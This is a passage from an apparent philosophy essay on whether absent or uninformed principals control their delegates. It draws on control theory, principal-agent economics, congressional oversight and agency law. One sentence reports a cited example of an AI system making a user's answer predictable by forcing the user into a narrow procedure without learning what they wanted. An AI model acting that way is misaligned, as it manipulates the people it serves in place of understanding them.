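Pavese has suggested elsewhere that it is enough to know that one's method is *sufficiently likely* to work. Shepherd and Carter reply with the example of Ticha, a good basketball player who thinks a shot has a 25 per cent chance of going in when it really has a 50 per cent chance. Her belief is false, so it can't be knowledge, but when she scores she does so intentionally. An owner who worries needlessly about an excellent builder seems to be in the same position. However, Ticha's success comes from her own skill at shooting, whereas the owner contributes mainly a skill at choosing builders, and someone who misjudges builders this badly may not have much of that skill.

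These examples help the silent owner less than they may seem to. Pujols doesn't know that he is succeeding, but he sees the ball leave the pitcher's hand and swings according to what he sees. The epistemic condition does not require the owner to know that the kitchen will turn out well, and Pujols satisfies something very like that condition until the bat meets the ball. Shepherd and Carter have a good case against the theory that control requires knowledge of success, but the intervention view doesn't need such a demanding theory.

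The copier is a closer match, since he gets no information about the lower sheets as he writes. But as Thompson observes, he would normally keep working until he had his ten copies. To leave him as uninformed as the owner, we have to seal the pad until next month. If he presses hard and such pads nearly always come out legible, it still seems right to say that he made the copies on purpose. But unlike a building site, a sealed pad doesn't change. Whether someone can do without knowledge of a process seems to depend on what the process does when she isn't looking, which control theory can describe precisely.

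### Steering and seeing

Engineers call a system controllable if, for any chosen state, some available input would take the system there from its present state. They call it observable if its state can be worked out from its outputs. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd give strict versions of both. Perfect controllability requires that every target state have an input that leads there with certainty, and perfect observability requires that no two states give the same reading. If a system has both, a controller can bring it to any desired state without error.

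The owner can have either property without the other. She has only the first in the Phone only case and only the second in the Photographs only case. Controllability requires that the right input exist, but she doesn't have to know which input it is.

An open-loop controller applies its input whatever state the system is in. Touchette and Lloyd's examples are a throttle and a hand brake. A closed-loop controller uses a measurement to choose the input. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a closed-loop controller is formally equivalent to a collection of open-loop controllers, each acting on the states that are still possible after the measurement. Measurement lets a controller match its actions to the system's state, but doesn't give it any new actions.

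### Ten rows of tiles

Suppose the builder is tiling a wall, and let x(t) be the distance in millimetres between row t and its place in the owner's plan. The error in each row depends partly on the row before:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here w(t) is a fresh random slip with mean zero and variance 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical slip is about a millimetre.) u(t) is any correction the owner orders, and a is the proportion of one row's error that the builder carries into the next. The builder starts with an error of zero.

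If the owner can't look, she has to fix every u(t) in advance. Fixed corrections can offset a lean she predicted, but they can't reduce the variance, because they don't depend on the slips. The variance after ten rows is 1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a¹⁸. If she sees every row, she can order a correction of −a·x(t), which cancels the old error and leaves only the latest slip. If she looks once, after the fifth row, she can cancel the error built up by then, but later slips still accumulate.

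| What the builder does with an error | a | Variance, no looking | Variance, one look after row five | Variance, a look at every row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects half of it in the next row | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Copies it into the next row | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Exaggerates it by a fifth | 1.2 | 85 | 12 | 1 |

If the owner never looks, the typical error after ten rows is about 1.2 millimetres with the builder who corrects, 3.2 with the one who copies and 9.2 with the one who exaggerates. After thirty rows, the errors are about 1.2, 5.5 and 360 millimetres. Not looking adds less than a fifth of a millimetre to the correcting builder's error, however high the wall is. With the exaggerating builder, the added error grows without limit as the wall gets higher, though on a wall of ten rows, one look halfway up would avoid most of it.

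In the first column of variances, the owner's loop is open, but the builder who makes corrections has a feedback loop of his own. The value of a describes how well he corrects, which is only part of what tracking requires, because a builder who has misread the plan can bring every row to the wrong place with the same variance of 1.33.

The value of a also determines how long the owner's own influence lasts. Suppose she has the first row raised by a millimetre just before she leaves. By the tenth row, the correcting builder has reduced the effect to about 0.002 millimetres, the copying builder has preserved it, and the exaggerating builder has increased it to about five millimetres. A delegate who removes his own errors also removes any one-off change the principal made to the work. Her influence can last only through what he corrects towards, such as the plan on the wall, or through her having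 chosen him. This is a reason to think that instructions, limits, incentives and the choice of delegate are the right things for Premise 2 of the influence argument to mention.

The owner also needs some idea of a to leave the builder alone sensibly. Knowing how the process behaves in this way is close to the know-how in Beddor and Pavese's theory, whereas she could learn x(t) from a photograph. An owner who has employed the same builder five times may have a very good idea of a. The epistemic condition covers both kinds of knowledge, what is happening and what an intervention would do, but the silent owner may lack only the first.

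### What a bit of information can buy

How much looking can add has a general limit, which Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved for a single step of control. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. A fair coin that nobody has looked at carries one bit of uncertainty, and a coin that is certain to show heads carries none. In general the entropy is −Σ p·log₂ p, summed over the possible states, where p is the probability of each. The information a controller gains is the average reduction in its uncertainty about the state. The theorem is

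ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

where ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty that control with feedback removes, ΔH(open) is the most that open-loop control could remove, and I is the information gained. Feedback can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty for each bit the controller learns.

The smallest case has two states. Suppose the owner can control the kitchen heating from her tent with a single button, which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. She wants it off, and it is equally likely to be on or off. The heating is perfectly controllable, since she can switch it from either state to the other or leave it as it is. But if she presses the button without knowing whether the heating is on, it is still equally likely to be on or off, so she has removed no uncertainty.

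Now suppose a neighbour tells her whether the heating is on, and is right nine times out of ten. She presses the button when he says it is on. The heating then ends up off with a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. She has removed 0.531 of the original 1 bit, which is exactly how much information the neighbour gave her. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore supplies only a little over half of the information she needed.

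If she has a different button that cuts the power, she can remove the whole bit without being told the current state. Cutting the power is a reset, an action that leads to the same state from every starting point. Touchette and Lloyd remark that information was needed in the two-state case only because the available actions rearranged the states without merging them. An instruction can also work as a reset. She can say "make sure the heating is off" without knowing whether it is on, because the builder will check for her, whereas "switch the heating over" is useless unless she knows its state.

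Resets are a good way to cope with ignorance when the state they produce is acceptable, but they destroy whatever was there before. If the owner had the builder strip the kitchen to bare brick, she would know exactly what it looked like. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft on how agents sense and influence their surroundings, proves that an agent can predict a target perfectly by overwriting it, while learning nothing about the target's original hidden state. In one example, an AI system makes a user's later answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow procedure, without finding out what the user wanted. Being certain about an outcome is therefore poor evidence of understanding the task.

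Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either. If the neighbour were *always* wrong, the owner would leave the heating alone when it was on and switch it on when it was off, so it would always end up on. Touchette and Lloyd's criterion counts a controller with such a sensor as optimal, since it removes all the uncertainty. They acknowledge this limitation and describe the ability to limit entropy as only a prerequisite for control.

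The theorem is also easy to misapply. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the result, emphasises that the open-loop term is the best reduction achievable from *any* initial uncertainty, not from the one the controller happens to face. Its example can be adapted to a boiler with 32 possible conditions, one of which is working properly. Each condition has a matching action that leaves the boiler working, and any other action leaves it with one of the 31 faults at random. Suppose the owner has narrowed the fault down to two equally likely candidates. With one more bit of information, she repairs the boiler and no uncertainty remains. If she guesses, she is wrong half the time, and her uncertainty rises from one bit to about 3.5. Lacking one bit of information therefore leaves her with about 3.5 bits more uncertainty than she would otherwise have had, so the theorem does not limit the loss from ignorance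 to the amount of information missing.

The theorem covers only goals of reducing entropy over a single step, as *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) notes, but a six-week renovation has many steps. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak because it shows only that some strategy obeys the limit, so others may not.

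### How often she needs to hear

The data-rate theorem is about processes that go on indefinitely. To keep such a process from running away, a controller must receive information about it at least as fast as its errors grow. For linear systems without noise, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the smallest capacity that permits stabilisation as the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues. An eigenvalue here is the factor by which an error of a certain kind is multiplied at each step, like a in the tiling example, and it is unstable if its size is greater than one. Analogous theorems hold for systems with noise.

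The threshold is zero for the builder who corrects errors and log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits per row, for the builder who exaggerates them by a fifth. In the second case, one yes-or-no answer every three rows would exceed the threshold if the owner and her informant had agreed on the best possible code, but one every four rows would fall just short. If errors doubled from row to row, she would need at least one bit per row.

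According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the critical rate depends only on the unstable part of the system. A principal who only wants to prevent errors from growing without limit can therefore leave the self-correcting parts of a task out of the reports. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, which considers links that garble messages, finds that each unstable eigenvalue creates a demand for a reliable message stream. Reports on one runaway problem can't replace reports on another, so the owner needs to hear about both the damp and the budget if both are getting out of control.

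These rates assume that she can act on what she hears. They are the minimum needed to keep errors bounded, and an owner who wants straight tiles will need higher rates.

Past supervision may help little with an unstable process. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a system whose state moves chaotically, so that small differences quickly become large. They applied feedback from step 50, which held the state close to an unstable point. When they switched it off at step 150, the instability returned at once. They observe that in such systems a controller that doesn't know the state "merely acts as a perturbation". A principal who watches a task like this closely for a month and then leaves is soon no better off than if she had never watched it.

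### Whether a reliable blind plan is control

The tile figures fit Shepherd's account of control as a rate of success. Suppose a row counts as a success if it is within two millimetres of its place, and the slips follow a bell curve. If the owner looks at every row, the tenth row succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. If she doesn't look, the rate is 92 per cent for the correcting builder, 47 per cent for the copying builder and 17 per cent for the exaggerating builder. If these rates measure her control, she loses almost none of it through ignorance in the first case and most of it in the last. Under Premise 6, all three cases are alike, since in each she lacks the means and the knowledge to change the work under way.

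Defenders of the intervention view can accept the arithmetic but deny that a success rate measures *her* control. *Proof Explained* describes a process that ends in the same state whatever anyone does. The process alone produces the result, though an observer might credit it to a clever controller. In a variant, the process reaches that state only if the controller chooses a particular action. The controller still needs no information, but its choice affects the result.

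The owner's case resembles the variant if a different plan would have produced a different kitchen, or if she chose the correcting builder over the exaggerating one. It resembles the original process if every builder in town would have installed the same white units whatever she asked for. Touchette and Lloyd measure how far a controller determines the final state by how much we can learn about that state from the controller's input. By this standard, a blind plan can give a great deal of control. Engineers also speak of open-loop *control*, but they use the phrase to describe how an input affects an output, and can apply it to a toaster timer without deciding whether the person who set the timer is in control of the toast.

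The measure also gives the same result whether the person who chose the plan is asleep, unreachable or dead, like the founder of the library. The founder and the owner are both in control if control means having one's choices reliably carried out, but neither is if it means being able to make a difference now, even if the last row of tiles is straight.

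## Whether a power to overrule counts when its holder is uninformed

With only a phone, the owner can halt the work on any evening, but she never hears anything that would give her a reason to. Aghion and Tirole (1997) study people in much the same position in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In one of their examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions. The divisions hold much of the real authority, even though most of the formal authority is at the top of this chain.

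### What the right is worth

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and a delegate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and some would do so much damage that neither person wants to pick one at random. We can think of them as possible layouts for the owner's kitchen. The principal's prospects depend on four quantities:

- B is what she gains from the project that is best for her.
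- E is the probability that she finds out what each project would bring.
- e is the probability that the delegate finds this out.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of B that she can expect if the delegate's favourite project goes ahead. It is above 0 and at most 1, and it is higher the better his interests match hers.

If the principal keeps the formal authority, her expected gain, leaving aside the cost of investigating, is

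EB + (1 − E)eαB

The principal is informed with probability E, in which case she chooses the project that is best for her. Otherwise she has to rely on the delegate. If he is informed, he proposes his own favourite project, and she accepts it because her payoff from it, αB, is better than nothing. If neither of them is informed, they do nothing.

If she gives him the formal authority irrevocably, her expected gain is

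eαB + (1 − e)EB

He now chooses his favourite whenever he is informed, and follows her suggestion only when he isn't.

Suppose that B is 100, e is 0.8 and α is 0.7. A principal with a 0.2 chance of being informed can expect 20 + 44.8 = 64.8 if she keeps the right to overrule, and 56 + 4 = 60 if she gives it away. The right is worth more to a principal who is more likely to be informed, and it is worth nothing to one who is certain to be uninformed.

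| Chance that the principal is informed (E) | Expected gain if she keeps the right | Expected gain if she gives it away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.6 | 74 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 64.8 | 60 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 56 | 56 | 0 |

The difference is always Ee(1 − α)B. So, as Aghion and Tirole point out, it matters who has the right only when both people are informed and disagree. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they have the same favourite. If E is 0.2, e is 0.8 and α is 0.7, the principal will then overrule the delegate in about 5% of cases (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048).

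A wholly uninformed principal gets 56 either way. She still has the right to choose a different layout, but she doesn't know which one to choose, so she accepts whatever the builder proposes and no longer controls the decision. What she gets then depends on him. With a 0.8 chance that he is informed, she can expect 80 if his interests match hers completely, but only 8 if α is 0.1.

This counts against the view that the phone alone keeps the owner in control, but less clearly against the influence view. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal might raise α through recruitment, training, career prospects and rules that limit what the delegate may choose. Premise 2 relies on much the same kinds of influence, which can still work when E is zero. But Aghion and Tirole would not say that a high α gives the principal control. In their terms, the delegate has real authority whenever an uninformed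 principal accepts his proposal, even if he proposes what she would have chosen.

### What a blind veto can still do

The result for E = 0 depends on the assumption that the delegate's favourite is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. Suppose instead that the builder takes bribes from suppliers and favours layouts that would leave the owner 30 worse off on average. He is informed eight times in ten, so she can expect to lose 24 if he has the formal authority, whereas if she has it, she can refuse everything and lose nothing. The right to refuse can therefore be valuable to someone who knows nothing about a particular proposal, as long as she knows enough about the person making it. If a fellow climber tells the owner that her builder is a known fraud, her phone is useful to her even if she has seen no photographs.

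In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe how the principal can also use the right to get information she would otherwise lack. Suppose one of the projects would harm her, and the delegate can give her evidence that she can check at no cost. She can then refuse to approve anything until he shows her that his proposal isn't the harmful one. For example, an owner who knows nothing about wiring can forbid the builder to close up the walls until he has sent her an electrician's certificate.

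This doesn't help the owner who has only a phone, because no certificate can reach her. It would help only if she had arranged before leaving for the certificate to go to the bank that releases the builder's payments.

### Why a principal may prefer to know less

So far, E and e have been fixed, but in the model both depend on how hard each person investigates. The delegate works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what he gains from his own favourite project. The more likely the principal is to be informed, the less he investigates, because she may overrule him and waste his work. If she gives him the formal authority, he investigates more and she investigates less.

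Suppose that giving the right away raises e from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowers E from 0.2 to 0.1. The principal can then expect 66.5 + 0.5 = 67, more than the 64.8 she expected when she kept it. She can get almost as much by keeping the right and being too busy to use it often. If E drops to 0.1 and the builder responds by raising e to 0.9, she can expect 66.7. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates can then count on some freedom. A manager can't get the same effect by promising to work less, since nobody would believe the promise.

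However, a principal can gain more without having more control. Aghion and Tirole call the principal's reduced influence over the choice of project a loss of control, which she accepts in exchange for the delegate's initiative. The exchange can be worthwhile. This is a reason to be careful about measuring control by success rates, since by that measure a principal could gain control by giving up her say.

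### The quiet committees

The United States Congress often looks like a principal with E close to zero. It has formal authority over federal agencies but holds few hearings on most of them. According to the political scientist James Q. Wilson, neither Congress nor the White House watches regulatory agencies closely, and the agencies operate with substantial autonomy.

Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, reply that Congress would look just as inactive if it firmly controlled the agencies. Its committees can use an agency's budget to reward it and can influence who is appointed to run it, while their staff informally monitor its work. Committees save hearings and investigations for agencies that get out of hand, and they need to hold them less often when the threat of them works well.

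Their test case is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. In the 1970s it took on oil companies, cereal makers, undertakers and, most notoriously, television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people considered it the typical runaway agency. After hostile hearings that September, Congress halted the most controversial investigations and restricted the commission's powers over the next two years.

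Weingast and Moran argue that the FTC had been doing what its overseers in the Senate wanted. Congress had initiated or prompted most of the rules that caused the outcry, and as late as 1977 it was criticising the commission for moving too slowly. Then the membership of the Senate's consumer subcommittee changed. Only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and members' average length of service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7.

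Weingast and Moran measured what the senators wanted using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These scores alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran also compared the scores with the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee scored higher, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses.

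If Weingast and Moran are right, the FTC followed its overseers' wishes for years with very little visible intervention, but not necessarily the wishes of Congress as a whole. The subcommittee scored well above the Senate average for most of the period, and Weingast and Moran conclude that the weak link is between Congress and its own committees. So even on their account, Congress, the inattentive principal, had lost some control of the agency to a few of its own members.

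The political scientist Terry Moe attacked this account in 1987. According to adambrown.info's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the paper, Moe argues that theories of congressional dominance assume control and then illustrate how it might work, so they establish only that control is possible. Moe also disputes the FTC studies and says they neglect other institutions that influence the bureaucracy. Moe and Jonathan Bendor had earlier tried to explain what agencies do by looking at the whole system of their dealings with politicians and interest groups (Bendor and Moe 1985).

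The scores and the caseload could have risen together even if the subcommittee had no influence on the commission. If voters grew keener on consumer protection in the late 1960s, they might have elected keener senators and also given the FTC its own reasons to bring more consumer cases. Similarly, a builder and his client may both start choosing green tiles because they are in fashion.

### How to tell a controlled agency from a runaway one

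In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal overrules the delegate only if she is informed and they disagree. She therefore never overrules him if she is always uninformed (E = 0) or if they always agree (α = 1), and someone who only counts her interventions can't tell these two cases apart.

The count can mislead in other ways. A delegate who expects the principal to reject his favourite option may not propose it, which Aghion and Tirole call self-censorship. A principal may also leave minor matters alone on purpose, to build a reputation for interfering only when it is important. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she could have gained by overruling him. Asking whether she has the right to intervene doesn't separate the two cases, because she has that right in both.

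Cases where one side's wishes change and the other's stay the same would be more useful evidence. If the overseers change their minds and the agency follows before anyone threatens it, the overseers probably influence it. If the agency instead moves towards the views of a new head while the overseers' wishes stay the same, they probably don't. It would also help to know what the agency does once the threat is gone, for example after the committee loses its say over the budget. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation court. Whom lobbyists court could also be evidence, because they have good reason to find out who really decides.

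The turnover of 1977 came fairly close to such an experiment, because the subcommittee changed much more than the Senate as a whole. If anticipation alone had been enough, the FTC should have changed course by itself, but it was still at odds with the subcommittee in 1979. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to cases already in progress, and perhaps to the stubbornness or short-sightedness of the FTC's chairman, who had been on the staff of the old Senate committee. Even if they are right, quiet influence worked mainly while the commission and its overseers were allies, and Congress had to intervene when they disagreed. The episode therefore supports the intervention view well, because it shows why the power to intervene matters.

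Later research also casts doubt on whether the committees are so quiet. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) say it is a misperception that committees are unwilling to monitor agencies, and cite work showing that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight significantly affects what agencies do. If they are right, Congress is a weaker example of control by an uninformed principal than either side of the debate about the FTC supposed.

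### Police patrols and fire alarms

An outsider may also overlook how Congress finds things out. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two kinds of oversight to police patrols and fire alarms. McCubbins explains that legislators on patrol look for misconduct, while those who rely on alarms wait for people to bring them complaints.

Alarms take up less of legislators' time and alert them only to problems that somebody cares about, which they can then take credit for dealing with. Like Pettit's herdsman, McCubbins's legislators don't need to know every detail, only enough to judge with some accuracy whether the agency is serving their interests.

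Someone has to be able to raise the alarm, and the law can help. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce that they are considering an issue, invite comments, respond to the evidence and keep a record of the final votes. This makes it hard for an agency to present Congress with a new policy that already has supporters. People who stand to lose have time to complain before the agency decides. On McCubbins's account, the Act guides what the agency does and also makes later intervention easier.

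An alarm system can give a principal a low E for most decisions and a high E for those going wrong, which are the ones she would want to overrule. The model uses a single E for every case, so it understates the value of her authority. But alarms don't protect everyone equally. An industry with good lawyers will notice a bad rule at once, whereas a million customers who each lose a few dollars may never notice. McCubbins concedes that participation may be unrepresentative, and says that this does not hurt legislators politically because groups that stay silent are less likely to matter in elections. Alarms may therefore be enough to give legislators control, but they do little for those customers.

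Hall and Miler (2008) argue that procedures and statutes can reduce the need for legislators to intervene but cannot eliminate it, because such controls occasionally depend on interventions to work. If legislators never responded to alarms about an agency, the agency would eventually stop worrying about them.

Congress also finds it harder to respond than an owner with a phone. To reverse an agency's decision by law, it needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. McCubbins notes that an agency may therefore be able to protect its policy by pleasing just one chamber or the president. A principal may thus be well informed and have the formal right to overrule, but be unable to use it because its members disagree.

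### When delegation becomes abdication

In *Learning from Oversight* (1994), Lupia and McCubbins criticise both scholars who equate delegation with abdication and those who assume that oversight is enough to deal with the problems of delegation. In *Who Controls?* (1994), Lupia and McCubbins ask what must be true for a principal not to regret delegating.

In their model, the delegate proposes a replacement for an existing policy, and the principal either accepts it or keeps the existing one. The knowledge condition is that she knows enough to tell which of the two is better for her. The incentive condition is that the proposal that serves the delegate best is also the best one for her.

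| | The delegate does best by proposing what is best for her | He does better by proposing something else |
|---|---|---|
| She knows enough to judge the proposal | She gets her ideal policy | She ends up no worse off than before |
| She doesn't know enough | She ends up no worse off, but may reject a good proposal | She may end up worse off than before |

Only the last case exposes her to harm. She can protect herself either through knowledge, which the intervention view emphasises, or through a delegate with the right incentives, which the influence view emphasises. But a delegate with the right incentives doesn't guarantee her the best result if she is ignorant and can overrule him, because she may reject exactly what she wanted. If the owner who can only phone gets nervous and orders the excellent builder to stop moving a wall, her power to intervene has made the kitchen worse.

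Lupia and McCubbins doubt that a principal can usually choose a delegate who shares her aims, because screening is difficult. She will therefore often have to learn about the proposal, perhaps from a third party who may lie to her. They identify four conditions that help: the informant or the delegate goes to trouble or expense that she can observe, lying carries a penalty, the informant wants the same outcomes as she does, or somebody is likely to check what he says.

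A penalty for lying keeps an informant honest only if it exceeds what he would gain by lying. In the paper's example, an informant gets $11 if the principal rejects the proposal and $19 if she accepts proposal X. If X is bad for her, he would gain $8 by telling her it is good, so a $10 penalty is enough to keep him honest. If the proposal were instead Y, which would give him $24 if she accepted it, he would gain $13 by lying, so he would lie and pay the penalty. An owner who relies on a surveyor should therefore ask what the surveyor stands to lose by misleading her, and whether the builder could offer him more.

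Using this approach, Lupia and McCubbins conclude that ordinary members of the US Congress can exert considerable control over what government does, while most legislators in Britain and Japan are relatively powerless. They attribute the difference to the rules and structure of the legislatures, not to how much legislators personally know about policy.

In the model, the principal can say no before anything happens, but the owner who has only photographs cannot. Her case meets the conditions that McCubbins himself lists as allowing a delegate to harm his principal: the delegate can act without first getting her consent, their interests conflict, and she has no effective check on what he does.

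### When the power to intervene gets in the way

Levit (2017), in *When Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, shows that the power to intervene doesn't always give an informed principal more influence. In Levit's model, the principal knows how large a project should be. The delegate doesn't, and prefers larger projects than she does. She tells him what to do, he chooses a size, and she can then change it at some cost to herself.

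Suppose the owner is in full contact and only she knows how much money she has. The builder wants a grand kitchen for his portfolio, but he doesn't want her to run out of money halfway through. She tells him funds are tight and he should keep the job small. If she couldn't intervene later, he would have to take the warning fairly seriously, because ignoring it might leave him with a half-finished kitchen and an unpaid bill.

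If she can intervene, he has two reasons to take her claim that money is tight less seriously. First, cutting the job back is costly for her, so she will probably do it only partway. He can therefore start with something even larger than he wants and let her trim it. Second, he can test her claim by choosing a large kitchen. If she leaves it alone, money was not so tight after all, and if money really is tight, she will step in and correct his mistake. She can foresee this and has an incentive to exaggerate her poverty even more, so he believes her even less.

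In some cases the principal would do better overall without the power to intervene. In others the power helps, particularly if the delegate loses pay or reputation when she uses it. So Levit's result doesn't give principals a general reason to give up the power, but it does mean that the builder might be more likely to follow the owner's parting instructions if he knows she can't correct him afterwards.

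A principal may also do too much of the work herself. *Gaining control by losing control* (Kim, Rodivilov and Shin, 2026) studies projects with two stages, such as development followed by production. The principal can do the first stage herself or leave it to the delegate. Only the delegate can do the second stage, and only he knows how costly it will be.

If the principal does the first stage herself, she can't commit to holding back on projects with poor prospects. Once she has agreed the terms, success is worth having even on those projects, so she puts in more effort than she would have promised beforehand. This gives the delegate more reason to pretend that production will be expensive, and she has to pay him more to be honest. If he does the first stage, he will shirk unless she pays him enough, so she pays for effort only on projects with good prospects. Hands-on management is better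 when effort is cheap, because it avoids shirking, and hands-off management becomes better as effort gets more expensive. In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues add that a principal may sensibly delegate the first stage even if she could do it at a lower cost.

Despite the title, the principal in this model gains a better return. She directs effort to better projects through the terms she sets, and in that respect the model supports the influence view. But she gains no ability to change the work once it is under way.

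Interference does not always discourage people either. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) starts from the example of Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for fifty versions of a cardboard box before approving one. Apple's designers often said his involvement motivated them. In the paper's model, the delegate looks for an idea and the principal then investigates whether it is any good. She may then reject an idea he would have liked to pursue, or save them both from a bad one.

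If the principal's and delegate's interests are close and the extra information is valuable enough, the delegate works harder when the principal is involved than when he is left alone, because an idea that survives her scrutiny is more likely to succeed. Orzach and Quist use this to distinguish a hands-off manager from an absentee, and a hands-on manager from a micromanager, who interferes just as much but wastes other people's work. So we can't tell whether a principal is managing well from how often she intervenes, just as we couldn't tell whether Congress was in control from how often it held hearings.

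### Competence and control

A principal can try to avoid these problems by choosing her delegate carefully, but the most capable delegate may not be the one whose interests are closest to hers. Suppose an expert builder has an e of 0.9 and an α of 0.5, while the owner's cousin has an e of 0.5 and an α of 0.9. With B at 100, an owner who knows nothing can expect 45 from either of them. But for any nonzero chance that she is informed, her right to overrule is worth nine times as much with the expert, because he more often has a definite proposal and it more often differs from hers. An owner who expects to be out of touch therefore loses little by leaving her cousin in charge and a good deal more by leaving the expert in charge.

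The delivery company's trade-off with its drivers is similar to what the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call the governor's dilemma. Anyone who governs through others needs them to be competent, but competent people are hard to control, and controlling them tightly makes the policy more likely to fail.

They regard this as a problem of power as well as information. In the kitchen example, suppose the roof is off and only one builder in the valley knows how to put it back. The owner has daily photographs, a working phone and the right to dismiss him. She can see that he is ignoring her plan for the window, but they both know that if she dismisses him, the rain will come in. She meets the physical and epistemic conditions as well as anyone could, but his expertise still gives him a good deal of control over where the window goes. She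 could have avoided this by dividing the work among several builders, so that she could replace any one of them, but then perhaps nobody on the site would have understood the whole roof.

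## How courts treat distant and uninformed principals

The owner whose roof is off has a clear right to dismiss her builder but very little power over him. Judges have had to decide whether such a right amounts to control, whether influence does, and whether it matters that the person in charge was far away and uninformed. Their answers differ, partly because they were deciding different questions, such as who must pay a supplier or whether a general should be executed.

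### The right to control a delegate

Lawyers call a delegate an "agent" if he has agreed to act on the principal's behalf and, in the words of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), "subject to the principal's control". American courts take "control" to mean a right to control. Justia's *CACI No. 3705. Existence of "Agency" Relationship Disputed*, a model instruction for California juries, quotes a 1951 ruling that the principal need not exercise this right and that nobody need supervise the work. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, for federal juries, also accepts either control or the right to control.

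A builder who only has to deliver a finished kitchen may be an independent contractor rather than the owner's agent, because she has no right to tell him how to work. But if she authorises him to order cabinets in her name, he is probably her agent for that purpose, so let us suppose she has.

*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains that the principal must keep a power or right to instruct the delegate during the work. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (roughly its chief drafter), adds in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the principal can end the delegate's authority even if doing so breaks a contract. A power that the principal can't take back is usually not an agent's authority. For example, a borrower may give a lender the power to sell her shares if she fails to repay him. The American Law Institute calls this a power given as security and distinguishes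 it from agency.

In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a Californian ballot initiative against same-sex marriage had no principal in this sense. The voters passed the initiative, but the state's officials declined to defend it in court, so the sponsors wanted to defend it themselves as agents of the people of California. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they were not agents, since they answered to nobody and decided for themselves what to argue. Yet they were working for exactly what the voters had chosen, like the neighbour who replants the owner's garden as she would have wanted. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, thought the majority had missed the point of a ballot initiative. His objection is understandable, because voters tend to use initiatives when they don't trust their officials. But it concerns who may speak for the voters in court, and doesn't show that the voters controlled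 the sponsors.

Under these rules, the silent owner is still the principal in week three. The American Law Institute lists the events that end a delegate's authority, including the principal's death and her revocation of that authority, but loss of contact is not among them. However, a revocation takes effect only when the delegate has notice of it. If she writes from her tent to dismiss the builder and the letter sits in a base camp for a month, he goes on acting for her, and she owes the cabinet maker for whatever the builder orders in the meantime.

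The rules also cover her change of mind about the breakfast bar. A delegate has authority to act if, at the time, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that she wants him to. So the builder may order the bar unless he should realize from the circumstances that she would no longer agree, for example because her son has rung to cancel it on her behalf. According to DeMott, he must interpret her instructions as he reasonably thinks she would want at the time he decides how to act. This is close to tracking, except that courts excuse him for failing to act on reasons he had no way of knowing.

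DeMott describes a delegate of this kind as an extension of the principal, whereas a trustee is a substitute for someone. An extension requires a principal who still exists, so the legal difference between the owner and the dead founder of the library is that the owner is alive. Even so, if she dies on the mountain on Monday, the builder keeps his authority until he has notice of her death.

A person can also sign a durable power of attorney, which lets her agent keep acting for her after she loses mental capacity. He remains her agent even though she may spend years unable to assess what he does, instruct him or dismiss him. So although the law defines agency partly by the principal's control, it does not always require a principal who can intervene. The law presumably allows this for practical reasons, such as the need for someone to pay her bills.

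An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of his work, whether or not the employer knows about them. Knowledge matters more for ratification, in which a principal adopts an agent's act after the event. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports on a company whose agent had broken a telemarketing law. The court held that the company had not ratified the acts, because it didn't know of the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

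### Control of fighters in another country

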